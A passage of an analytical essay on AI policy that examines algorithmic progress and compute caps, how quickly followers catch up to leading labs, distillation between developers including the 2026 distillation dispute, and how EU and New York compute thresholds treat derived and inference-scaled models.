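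*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reaches a similar division using a different method. Excluding the effect of cheaper hardware, it splits the gain of about 100× between GPT-2 and nanochat into roughly 8× from better data, 5× from better learning algorithms and 2.5× from fitting the software to the chips. These are rough guesses, chosen to show that the total is plausible. The essay also argues that the chip-related gains are limited, since no developer can use more than 100% of a chip's capacity.

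Both explanations are probably right about different periods. The switch to Transformers dominates any comparison that starts in 2012, while data explains more of what has happened since 2023. As Ho observes, capabilities improved over the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale-dependence. This makes a compute cap look weaker, because a company under a cap can still hire mathematicians to write problems and use small training runs to compare ways of filtering text. But it can't keep improving its data forever by filtering the same web pages, and nobody has published a good measurement of how far synthetic data can replace new text.

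### What it costs to discover a better method

A limit on compute might still slow research if experiments take a lot of it. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open-weight models. For each one, Barnett added up the compute for all the experiments reported in the original paper and noted how much hardware the researchers had used.

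About half of the 36 innovations would have been possible under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, or under a limit of eight H100 chips. Nine took almost no compute because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and could be checked without a full training run. Among the others, the compute used for experiments grew 2.53× a year (95% interval 1.86× to 3.38×). If that continued, the median innovation in this group would take 10^24 FLOP by 2028, and a cap at that level could begin to slow progress. Barnett concluded that compute caps alone and US export controls on chips were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

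The figures leave out a lot of research. Published papers rarely report failed experiments, and the first paper on a method often doesn't show that it works in a large model. The catalogue also excludes the private methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. On the other hand, these researchers had little reason to limit their compute use. Under a cap, they could have run smaller experiments or stopped unpromising ones sooner.

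Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, seem at first to contradict Barnett. They call an advance compute-independent if it helps about equally at low and high compute, and compute-dependent if it helps little, or even does harm, until compute is high. In small GPT-2-style models, three compute-independent advances together gave a 3.5× gain, while the compute-dependent ones gave no benefit or made the models worse. They class the Transformer as compute-dependent and estimated its gain at 20× to 50×, based on the original translation results. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, co-author Josephson (2025) estimated that perhaps 99% of all historical gains came from compute-dependent advances and said the largest advances needed a great deal of compute to develop and validate.

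The study supports the claim about benefits better than the claim about development. It defines a compute-dependent advance by the scale at which the advance helps, and Sanderson and colleagues note that researchers may first find such an advance in a small experiment. Barnett measured the compute used to find advances. The Transformer shows that an advance can take little compute to find and still help more at larger scales. By Barnett's count, all the experiments in the original paper took 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips, which one H100 running at half its peak speed could match in under a day. Yet the design's advantage over an LSTM was still growing at the largest scales at which anyone has compared them.

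The Chinchilla correction, by contrast, fixed a mistake that mattered little until training runs were very large, and finding the mistake took a series of expensive runs at different sizes. Some inventions may look useless in every experiment that a strict compute cap allows, so researchers under the cap would never learn what they had missed. Leading companies can often avoid this problem by testing at intermediate sizes and extrapolating. But Josephson points out that a "small" experiment at such a company can now occupy hundreds of H100s, far more than most independent researchers can get.

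The effect therefore depends on the form of the limit. A cap on the size of each training run, like the one in most treaty proposals, would limit the benefits of methods that depend on scale but allow any number of small experiments. Barnett's caps are stricter, since they limit all the compute a developer can use in a given period or all the hardware it can own. A country under export controls can also read about methods that others discovered with more compute. DeepSeek's engineers built on published mixture-of-experts research, and they had enough chips to benefit from it.

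### Compute as an input to research

Economists have a standard way to describe how research effort becomes progress, and Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, apply it with experimental compute as the only input:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

In the long run, algorithmic efficiency (A) grows at λ/β times the growth rate of the compute spent on experiments (E). The constant λ reflects how much extra experiments help, and β reflects how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If the growth rate of experimental compute halves, the rate of algorithmic progress eventually halves too.

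Whitfill and colleagues used the model to forecast when AI systems will succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person a month. The forecast is 2029 if compute keeps growing at its past rate, and 2033 if growth slows around 2028, as OpenAI projects. The result depends on the assumption that extra researchers can't make up for missing experiments. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and also give a version with human labour as a second input. Their evidence from two model families is about how training compute affects performance, so it can't settle whether research needs compute, labour or both.

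AI systems that do research make that question more urgent. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments. It used eight open-ended tasks in AI research, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model, and gave each participant 40 hours on one H100. Participants proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone. Twenty-four human experts took part, at least two per task, and the best human attempt on each task became the baseline. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as that baseline (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it typically reached the same score in less than half the computing time. The leading models' efficiency on this measure has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

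In Whitfill's equation, choosing better experiments has the same effect as increasing E. If a government halved a company's experimental compute, better AI researchers might make up the loss within months. That would undermine the bottleneck argument, at least for innovations whose value can be seen in small experiments.

Several details of TasteVal make the conclusion less secure. The models' final scores, regardless of speed, doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. Each task had a fast and reliable scoring method, and when Jaffe and Sherburn withheld it on four tasks, the two models they tested became roughly half as efficient. The budget also excluded the compute the models used to think, which a limit on total hardware would restrict too. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) answers with an early "no", based on a separate evaluation called InnovationEval.

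The tasks are also weak evidence about inventions on the scale of the Transformer. At half its peak speed, an H100 performs about 7 × 10^19 operations in 40 hours, more than the original Transformer experiments used, so the compute budget didn't rule out a discovery of that kind. But Jaffe and Sherburn found no structural component new to the literature in the models' 540 final submissions, and the human experts produced none either. The models mostly tuned and combined known methods. Small experiments suit that kind of work, so a cap on large training runs would do little to slow it.

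## Do cheaper models help followers catch up with leaders?

Better algorithms make it cheaper to match today's best model, but the company that trained it can use the same algorithms to train a better one. Followers can therefore reach old capabilities at lower cost every year and still stay behind.

### Two effects of rising efficiency

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe this with a simple model. A developer spends i dollars on training. The hardware of the day converts the money into b operations, and the algorithms of the day convert the operations into performance, p. In the extended version by Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), the chain is:

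b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b) = f_a(f_h(i))

Both functions improve over time, so the same money buys more performance. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

The access effect is that more actors can afford any given level of performance. The performance effect is that every actor, including the leader, gets more performance from the same spending. Pilz and colleagues apply both effects to large compute investors, secondary actors such as smaller AI companies, and compute-limited actors such as academics and hobbyists. For simplicity, they assume that each group keeps its spending constant, gets the same efficiency improvements as the others, and uses only the models it trains itself.

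The table shows an example with made-up numbers. In it, efficiency rises tenfold a year, and a dangerous capability, X, requires 10^27 FLOP of effective compute.

| Year | Large investor | Secondary actor | Compute-limited actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^25 | 10^23 |
| 1 | 10^27, reaches X | 10^26 | 10^24 |
| 2 | 10^28 | 10^27, reaches X | 10^25 |
| 4 | 10^30 | 10^29 | 10^27, reaches X |

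When the hobbyists reach X in year 4, the large investor still has 1,000 times their effective compute and has probably found other new capabilities. Large investors will therefore usually be the first to train a model with a given dangerous capability, such as carrying out cyberattacks on its own. There are exceptions. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of GPT-3's compute, and similar tools could help someone develop a biological weapon. A developer may also fail to notice what its model can do until after release.

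Pilz and colleagues call the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious actors the "critical period", and want governments to use it to build defences. Leading developers would test their models and report what they find. They could then use their stronger models, or run more copies, to find and fix software flaws before attackers with weaker models can exploit them. Governments could control other things an attacker needs, for example by requiring companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Developers could lengthen the period by keeping the weights of dangerous models private. If a capability favours attackers so heavily that defence is hopeless, governments may have to restrict its development instead.

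The simplifying assumptions leave out several factors that affect the gap between leaders and followers. Leaders have increased their spending faster than others and keep some methods secret, which widens the gap. Open-weight releases narrow it. The gap also closes wherever extra performance stops being useful. For example, programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget is no longer an advantage there.

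### Do diminishing returns close the gap?

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that language models in general are approaching a ceiling of this kind. They compare a "meek" developer, who always spends $1,000 on a training run, with a leader who starts at $1,000 and spends about 3.6 times more each year. Both benefit from better chips (1.4× a year) and better algorithms (2.8× a year). Reducible loss, the part of the prediction error (or loss) above the floor that no model can get below, falls as a power of effective compute, C, so the gap between the two developers is:

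gap = A × C_meek^(−α) − A × C_leader^(−α)

Since the leader's loss can't fall below the floor, the gap can't be larger than the meek developer's reducible loss, which keeps shrinking. With the paper's constants (A = 1,070 and α = 0.155), the gap peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years and falls to about 0.09 after ten, compared with a floor of 1.7 in the same units.

Convergence is much slower if α is small. Suppose α is 0.05, close to the 0.057 that researchers at OpenAI found in 2020, and the ratio between the two developers' budgets stays fixed. A shared 1,000-fold efficiency gain multiplies each developer's reducible loss by 1,000^(−0.05), or 0.71, so 71% of the gap between them remains. If α were 0.155, only 34% would remain. In the paper's own scenario, where the leader's spending keeps growing, an α of 0.057 delays the peak until about year ten.

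The paper's evidence from real models is mixed. Among models that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens, the best have moved closer to the overall leaders on benchmarks. But when Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by number of parameters, a rough proxy for training compute, the gap with the leaders looked constant or growing. The first result mostly reflects what people can afford to run. Models in a fixed price range catch up faster because a tenfold fall in running costs lets a user run a model ten times larger, which would have taken about a hundred times more compute to train.

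### Does a small gap in loss mean a small gap in ability?

Loss is an average over all kinds of text. A model that learns arithmetic gets better at predicting only a small share of tokens, but it can now do sums that a competing model can't. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add that their argument may fail for models that learn by trial and error instead of from human text.

Several of the same researchers revisited the question a year later in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), which proves that whether followers catch up depends on how one measures ability. On any measure with an upper limit, such as a percentage score, a developer with a fixed budget eventually catches up with one whose budget grows exponentially. On a measure without a limit, this happens only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute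 (given some conditions on the shape of the curve). That is extremely slow growth, since going from 10^24 to 10^48 FLOP raises this double logarithm by only about 0.7.

Whether a follower is catching up with a leader can depend on the measure. Suppose that a task consists of independent steps and that a model must get every step right. A model that fails each step with a small probability ε has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 0.69/ε steps. If the follower fails 2% of steps and the leader 1%, they complete a ten-step task 82% and 90% of the time, and the longest tasks they complete half the time have about 35 and 69 steps. If shared progress then cuts both error rates tenfold, their success rates on the ten-step task rise to 98% and 99%, and the gap shrinks from eight points to one. But the longest tasks they complete half the time now have about 350 and 690 steps, so the gap in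 task length grows tenfold.

Recent test results show a similar contrast. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, released in June 2026. GLM-5.2 scores 91.4% on the GPQA Diamond science test, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scores 92.9%. Both scores are close to the maximum, so this test can't show how far apart the two models are. On ExploitBench, where a model has to build working attacks on the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.2 scores 21.4% and Mythos Preview scores 57.2%.

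### Labs with a tenth of the compute

In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Ho asks whether labs with so much less compute can catch up through efficiency. An improvement that helps both sides equally doesn't narrow the gap, so these labs need improvements that help them more than the leaders.

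Richer labs can run more experiments and pay researchers more, which makes it harder for poorer labs to catch up by inventing better methods faster. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power. Poorer labs could also copy methods, as several did when they built their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI releasing its first, o1, some with several times less compute. But leaders copy too, and a follower that learned a new method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it. Distillation helps more, and Ho guesses that it narrows a tenfold gap several-fold without closing it. Ho concludes, on what the essay calls "pretty limited evidence", that poorer labs probably can't make up the whole difference.

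DeepSeek-V3 may look like a counterexample because it did as well as or better than Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier, on most benchmarks, with about one-eleventh of the chip-hours. DeepSeek reported training it for 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market with slower links between chips. Meta reported 30.8 million H100 hours for Llama. Nearly all of the saving came from DeepSeek-V3's mixture-of-experts design, which uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, while Llama uses all 405 billion. Both models trained on about 15 trillion tokens, and the usual formula for training compute gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3 and 3.8 × 10^25 for Llama.

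But Llama 3.1 wasn't the leading model, and anyone could use a mixture-of-experts design. DeepSeek-V3 scores 133 on Epoch AI's capability index. The original GPT-4, released 21 months earlier, scores 126 and took about six times as much compute to train, so the access effect clearly applied. But nine days before DeepSeek-V3 came out, OpenAI, the leader, had released the full version of o1, which scores 143. The 2.8 million hours also leave out the experiments before the final run, and MiniMax and Zhipu AI, at least, spend much more on experiments than on final runs.

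### How far behind are the followers?

A compute gap can be converted into a delay. If a follower has the same methods as the leader but less compute, and both grow at the same rate:

delay in years = log(leader's compute / follower's compute) / log(yearly growth in effective compute)

The compute used in leading training runs has grown about 5× a year. If better methods also make compute 6× more effective each year, effective compute grows 30× a year, and a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute is about eight months behind. The delay is ten months if methods improve 3× a year and seven months if they improve 10×.

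Measured delays are similar or somewhat shorter. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. CAISI has estimated the delay for individual Chinese models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports the results of its hacking tests in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings, includes a newer estimate from October 2026.

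| Follower | Date | Ability | Months behind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight models | January–May 2026 | General | 4, or 6 on a stricter test | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | General | About 8 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | General | About 6 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 | AISI |
| GLM-5.3 | October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 | Epoch AI |

The range in AISI's figure comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind, but we would expect a larger gap on longer tasks, given the error-rate example.

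The shortest estimates of the delay are probably too low. Epoch AI arrived at four months by counting an open-weight model as level with an older leading model unless the leading model was significantly better. The average difference in score was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year. Leading companies also keep some of their best models private, and open-weight models tend to do worse on benchmarks whose questions are secret. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a delay of 8 to 10 months on these private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months on public ones.

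Reports of near parity rely on other measures. In April, Caixin Global (2026), citing Stanford's AI Index, reported that the best American and Chinese models were 2.7% apart. In July, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) declared the American lead "all but erased" after Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, beat leading American models in a test of building web interfaces. CAISI and AISI then tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, where it did better than GLM-5.2 but fell far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. CAISI warned that its estimate of Kimi K3's cyber ability was less certain than its estimates for other models because it came from that one benchmark of 41 tasks.

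None of these figures shows a steady trend. Open-weight models were about three months behind on average between 2023 and October 2025, slightly less than in early 2026. AISI found that the delay in hacking had shrunk from 6 to 10 months in 2025. Pilz and colleagues' model predicts a roughly constant delay if the ratio of compute between leaders and followers stays about the same, and Ho tentatively thinks the ratio between American and Chinese labs has. These figures don't directly test the Meek Models argument, which concerns developers whose budgets don't grow.

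### When does a dangerous capability become cheap?

People often use evidence about who holds the lead to answer a separate question, when a particular dangerous capability will become cheap, and vice versa. A developer's lead depends on how much more compute and better methods it has than others, while the cost of a fixed capability depends on the progress that everyone shares. Suppose a capability costs $100 million to train today. If the compute needed falls 10× a year and the price of compute falls 1.4× a year, the capability will cost $1 million in about 21 months. If the compute needed falls only 3× a year, this will take a little over three years. The leader's advances in the meantime change these dates only if its new methods leak or others train on its models.

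Chip controls that hold a rival to a tenth of the leader's compute can preserve a lead, but they only delay the rival in reaching any fixed capability. For some harms, the timing of that capability matters more than the lead, because further improvement may add little to the danger. Fogelson and colleagues give the examples of reliably reproducing a known software vulnerability and guiding a novice through key steps toward a biological weapon. For other harms, such as breaking into actively defended networks, an attacker has to overcome defenders, and a developer with a better model can use its lead for defence.

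In the table of three actors, hobbyists didn't get capability X until year 4 because they had to train their own model. In practice, they can download a model with that capability as soon as any developer publishes the weights. They still need hardware to run it, but Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics chips matched the leading models from at most a year earlier. The critical period for hacking is therefore closer to half a year than to three years. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn public Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 per attack.

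Half a year is long enough to repair many software flaws if leading developers share what they find with their models, but it's very little time to pass a law on DNA screening and get every supplier to comply. A stronger model also may not help defenders in biology, since even a very capable protein predictor might not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker one. Governments that want defences such as DNA screening in place in time will have to start before any developer reports the capability they guard against.

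## How much does building on another developer's model save?

A developer who can use a stronger model doesn't have to repeat all the work behind it. For a single skill, such as solving mathematics problems, this can cut training compute by a factor of 100 or more. Across a broad range of abilities, the saving is probably several-fold. Laws based on training compute mostly don't account for this saving, so a new model can stay below a threshold that the model it learned from exceeds.

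### What the developer copies

Fine-tuning an open-weight model starts from a complete copy of its parameters, which contain everything the original training achieved. American companies also fine-tune Chinese models. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent US developers now build products on Chinese open models.

A developer can also copy a strong model's behaviour without having its parameters, through distillation. The developer sends many questions to the strong model, called the teacher, and trains its own model, the student, to give similar answers. In the original form of distillation, the student also learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to possible next words. If a sentence begins "The patient has a high", the teacher might give "fever" a probability of 60%, "temperature" 30% and "fence" almost nothing.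 Ordinary text contains only one of these words, so the student learns more per token from the full list. Companies that sell access to a closed model usually reveal little beyond the finished text, so outsiders train on that text, which most people now also call distillation.

*DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (2019) was an early success for the original form of distillation. Sanh, Debut and colleagues shrank BERT, a Google language model, by 40%. The smaller model kept 97% of BERT's performance on a set of language tests and ran 60% faster. The researchers wanted a model that was cheaper to run, which is still why most companies distil their own models.

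Building on another developer's model attracts competitors because it makes training cheaper. A model that learns to reason through reinforcement learning has to make many attempts at each problem, and many of them fail. A student model, which is trained on another model's outputs, skips most of this search. It receives worked solutions, often after the developer has removed the wrong ones, and learns from every token in them. In *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, a former Alibaba engineer said the appeal was that one expensive query could be used repeatedly.

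Training a model on another model's outputs can require little data. In one project that Reuters found, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples of around 5,000 tokens each, or about 4 billion tokens, to distill R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025, into smaller models. For a smaller model with 32 billion parameters, one pass through that data takes 6 × 3.2 × 10^10 × 4 × 10^9, or about 8 × 10^20 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 itself took 4 × 10^24 FLOP, about 5,000 times as much.

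### DeepSeek-R1 and its students

That comparison leaves out the compute used to pre-train the student. DeepSeek started with models from the Qwen2.5 family, which Alibaba had already trained on about 18 trillion tokens. The table lists a rough estimate of that compute alongside the scores Ho collected for Epoch AI. AIME is an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students, and MATH is a larger and easier set of competition problems.

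| Model | Active parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 4 × 10^24 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student, 32B | 32 billion | 3.5 × 10^24 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student, 14B | 14 billion | 1.5 × 10^24 | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student, 7B | 7 billion | 7.6 × 10^23 | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
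| Qwen student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 1.6 × 10^23 | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

DeepSeek saved a great deal of compute on the largest student because Alibaba had already done the pre-training, but with that pre-training included, the model took nearly as much compute as R1. The smaller students needed much less. The 7B model took about a fifth of R1's compute and came within five points of it on MATH, though it fell 22 points short on GPQA.

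Ho compared the students with models that had no such teacher. Distillation cut the pre-training compute needed to reach a given GPQA score several-fold, and cut the compute needed to reach a given MATH score by multiple orders of magnitude. Ho found the size of that difference suspicious, and there are several reasons to think the MATH result overstates what the students learned.

MATH is too easy to separate these models. The smallest student scores 84% on it, compared with R1's 97%, but it solves far fewer AIME problems than R1, and its GPQA score is only a little above the 25% expected from guessing. DeepSeek also built its two smallest students on versions of Qwen2.5 that Alibaba had already specialised in mathematics, so not all of their skill came from R1. And a developer can choose training examples that resemble the tests. A student trained on thousands of worked competition problems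 may do well on similar problems but poorly on tasks its training examples didn't cover. Small models are also often weak at recalling facts, because they have fewer parameters in which to store them.

There is less evidence on broader abilities. Olmo 3, an open model, outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Its developers used distillation along with other improvements, so Ho treats sixfold as an upper limit on what distillation contributed. OpenAI's "mini" models may have several times fewer parameters than the models they come from. In head-to-head comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, but the mini models do much worse on some benchmarks. These savings are in tokens and parameters, which don't convert directly into training compute. Ho "weakly" concluded that distillation can cut training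 compute several-fold across a wide range of abilities, and by much more for a developer who wants only a few.

The savings have limits. Ho would be surprised if a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad set of abilities. To reason well in many settings, a student probably also needs reinforcement learning, which requires additional software and compute. Some of the strongest methods are unavailable to outsiders. Meta trained some of its Llama 4 models alongside a much larger model that was still being trained, and the smaller models were trained on as much data as the larger one. A competitor buying answers one at a time could hardly reproduce that.

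### The dispute of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of secretly distilling its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly used resellers, one of which ran over 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with ordinary customers' requests.

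MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, mostly about coding and using software tools. When Anthropic released a new model in the middle of the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Moonshot accounted for 3.4 million exchanges and DeepSeek for 150,000. In some of its requests, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer. In others, it asked Claude to grade answers against a scoring guide, which would supply the rewards for reinforcement learning.

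The three cases differ greatly in scale. If each exchange had about 10,000 tokens, as Ho assumes, MiniMax could have collected at least 100 billion tokens, 25 times what DeepSeek used to distil R1. Ho thinks this much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. On the same assumption, DeepSeek got 1.5 billion tokens from Claude, enough to improve particular skills but unlikely to explain a whole model. However, Anthropic could see only the traffic to its own models. It also competes with the companies it accused, and its announcement doesn't include records that outsiders could check.

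Outsiders have looked for traces of distillation in the models' writing by grouping models that use similar words and phrases unusually often. One such analysis suggested that DeepSeek had switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to those of Google's Gemini. Ho was unsure how much weight this evidence deserves.

In September, US authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to AsiaOne. Commerce Department officials had raised the subject with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. A US official said the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and was open to acting against theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service limit the use of their models' outputs to build competing models.

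The two sides also disagree about how much distillation explains. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. A rough calculation supports the second view. Suppose distillation reduces a tenfold compute disadvantage to about threefold. The formula in the previous section implies that this would cut a follower's delay from eight months to about four. Most measured delays are between six and eight months, so Chinese developers are about where their compute and ordinary progress would put them without distillation. But outsiders don't know the compute gap precisely, and distillation may matter much more in areas such as coding, where MiniMax concentrated its requests.

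Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls, because extracting a model's abilities at this scale requires advanced chips. This is only partly convincing, because training a student model with 100 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens takes 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which 1,000 H100s could do in about a day and a half. Chip controls have much more effect on the pre-training that comes before distillation and the reinforcement learning that often follows it.

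### How the law counts derived models

Suppose a company trains a teacher model with 10^12 parameters on 2 × 10^13 tokens. That takes 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, more than the thresholds in the EU, California and New York. A competitor then pre-trains the example model from the first section, which has 100 billion parameters, and distils the teacher into it using 100 billion tokens of the teacher's answers. Under the EU guidelines, the count for the student model would be as follows.

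| Step | FLOP | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training the student | 6 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Generating the teacher's answers | 2 × 10^23 | Yes, unless the answers are public |
| Training the student on the answers | 6 × 10^22 | Yes |
| Training the teacher | 1.2 × 10^26 | No |
| Total for the student | about 6.3 × 10^24 | |

The student stays well below the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If the teacher's training counted, the student would be more than twelve times over it. Counting the compute used to generate the teacher's answers makes little difference unless the developer discards most of them. Discarded answers count too, so the student would cross the threshold if its developer kept only one answer in 20. The developer may struggle to estimate this compute if the teacher is a leading closed model, because the companies behind those models don't publish their number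 of parameters. For the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, the European Commission counts only compute that directly updates a model's parameters, which excludes the compute used to generate the teacher's answers.

DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) adds the original model's compute to that of a distilled version, but the Commission's annex expressly excludes the compute used to train a teacher model. DLA Piper's summary may fit companies that distil their own models, because the Commission treats whatever a provider does to a model after the large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. A small version that a company makes from its own flagship would therefore probably have the same obligations as the flagship, while a competitor's model trained on the flagship's answers would not.

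A separate test applies to fine-tuning someone else's model. A company that modifies a model generally becomes the provider of the result, and responsible for it, if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the limit is a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. A company that exceeds either limit when modifying such a model takes on the full systemic-risk duties.

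The Commission set the threshold at a third because it expects a modification of that size to change a model significantly, but much smaller modifications can do so too. Turning Qwen2.5-32B into a reasoning model took about 0.02% of its original training compute, by the estimates above. DLA Piper describes cases in which fine-tuning far below the threshold quickly changed what an open-weight model could do. The threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could still decide that a smaller modification made someone a provider. But a company that relies on the threshold will usually conclude that it has no new duties.

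The Commission can designate models below the threshold because of their capabilities. Spokesperson Thomas Regnier pointed to this power in 2025, after DeepSeek had shown that "frontier capabilities can also be reached with less compute", according to Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*. The power could close much of the gap for a student that matches its teacher. A student that trails the leaders is harder to designate this way, because the Commission compares its capabilities with those of the most advanced current models. By the time the student learns a dangerous skill, that skill may no longer place it among the most advanced, and the Commission would have to rely on other grounds, such as its market reach.

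The first version of New York's RAISE Act covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for distillation cost more than $5 million, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). The March 2026 amendment removed that clause, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains, and left a definition nearly identical to California's. So the student model in the example, at about 6% of the 10^26 threshold, will have no duties in New York when the act takes effect in January.

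The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) leaves it unclear whether a company that lightly fine-tunes another company's frontier model becomes a frontier developer. The act counts fine-tuning toward the model's compute, but defines a frontier developer by the compute that the developer itself has used or intends to use.

The deleted clause, which had a $5 million floor, might not have covered the student model either. Training it on the teacher's answers would take about 34,000 H100-hours, or roughly $100,000 at $3 an hour. If the price of the answers also counted as a compute cost, 100 billion tokens at $10 per million would add only $1 million. The clause would have applied mainly to developers who distilled on a much larger scale or discarded most of the answers they bought.

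## What happens when capability comes from running a model longer?

Inference scaling improves a finished model's performance by using more compute on each task, but the thresholds in the EU, California and New York don't include that compute. The example model with 10^11 parameters therefore counts as 6 × 10^24 FLOP under these laws, whether it answers in a second or works for a week.

### Longer reasoning, more attempts and more agents

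The simplest method is long reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. This lets it break a problem into parts, notice mistakes and try another approach. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) calls this sequential scaling because each step builds on earlier ones. Accuracy tends to rise with the logarithm of compute, so going from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens adds about as many percentage points as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

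A user can also run the model many times on the same problem and select one of the answers. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 5% chance of being correct, a hundred attempts give a 99.4% chance of at least one correct answer, but someone still has to find it. Software can test a program or check a formal proof, but for an essay or a business plan the user needs a judge, often another model. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a mathematical analysis, found that extra attempts help more than extra training when the judge is good and the task is easy enough. The advantage shrinks as tasks get harder.

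Repeated attempts also stop helping once the remaining problems are ones the model can't solve at all. Suppose that on each attempt it has a 5% chance of solving any given problem in half of a test, and no chance on the rest. The average is 2.5%, and applying that average to every problem predicts that a hundred attempts at each will solve 92% of the test. They actually solve about 50%, and further attempts add almost nothing.

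A model can also work as an agent, running in a loop with tools such as a web browser and a code interpreter and using the results to decide what to do next. Caparelli Piochi points out in *The Inference Gap* that one such task can involve hundreds of calls to the model, each with long reasoning. On MirrorCode, a test described in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), models can spend weeks rebuilding real programs from scratch, and by July the best had scored 56%. Several agents can share a job, but only as far as someone can divide the work and combine the results. Epoch AI published a report in July on how this limit could slow automated research.

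### What a hard task costs

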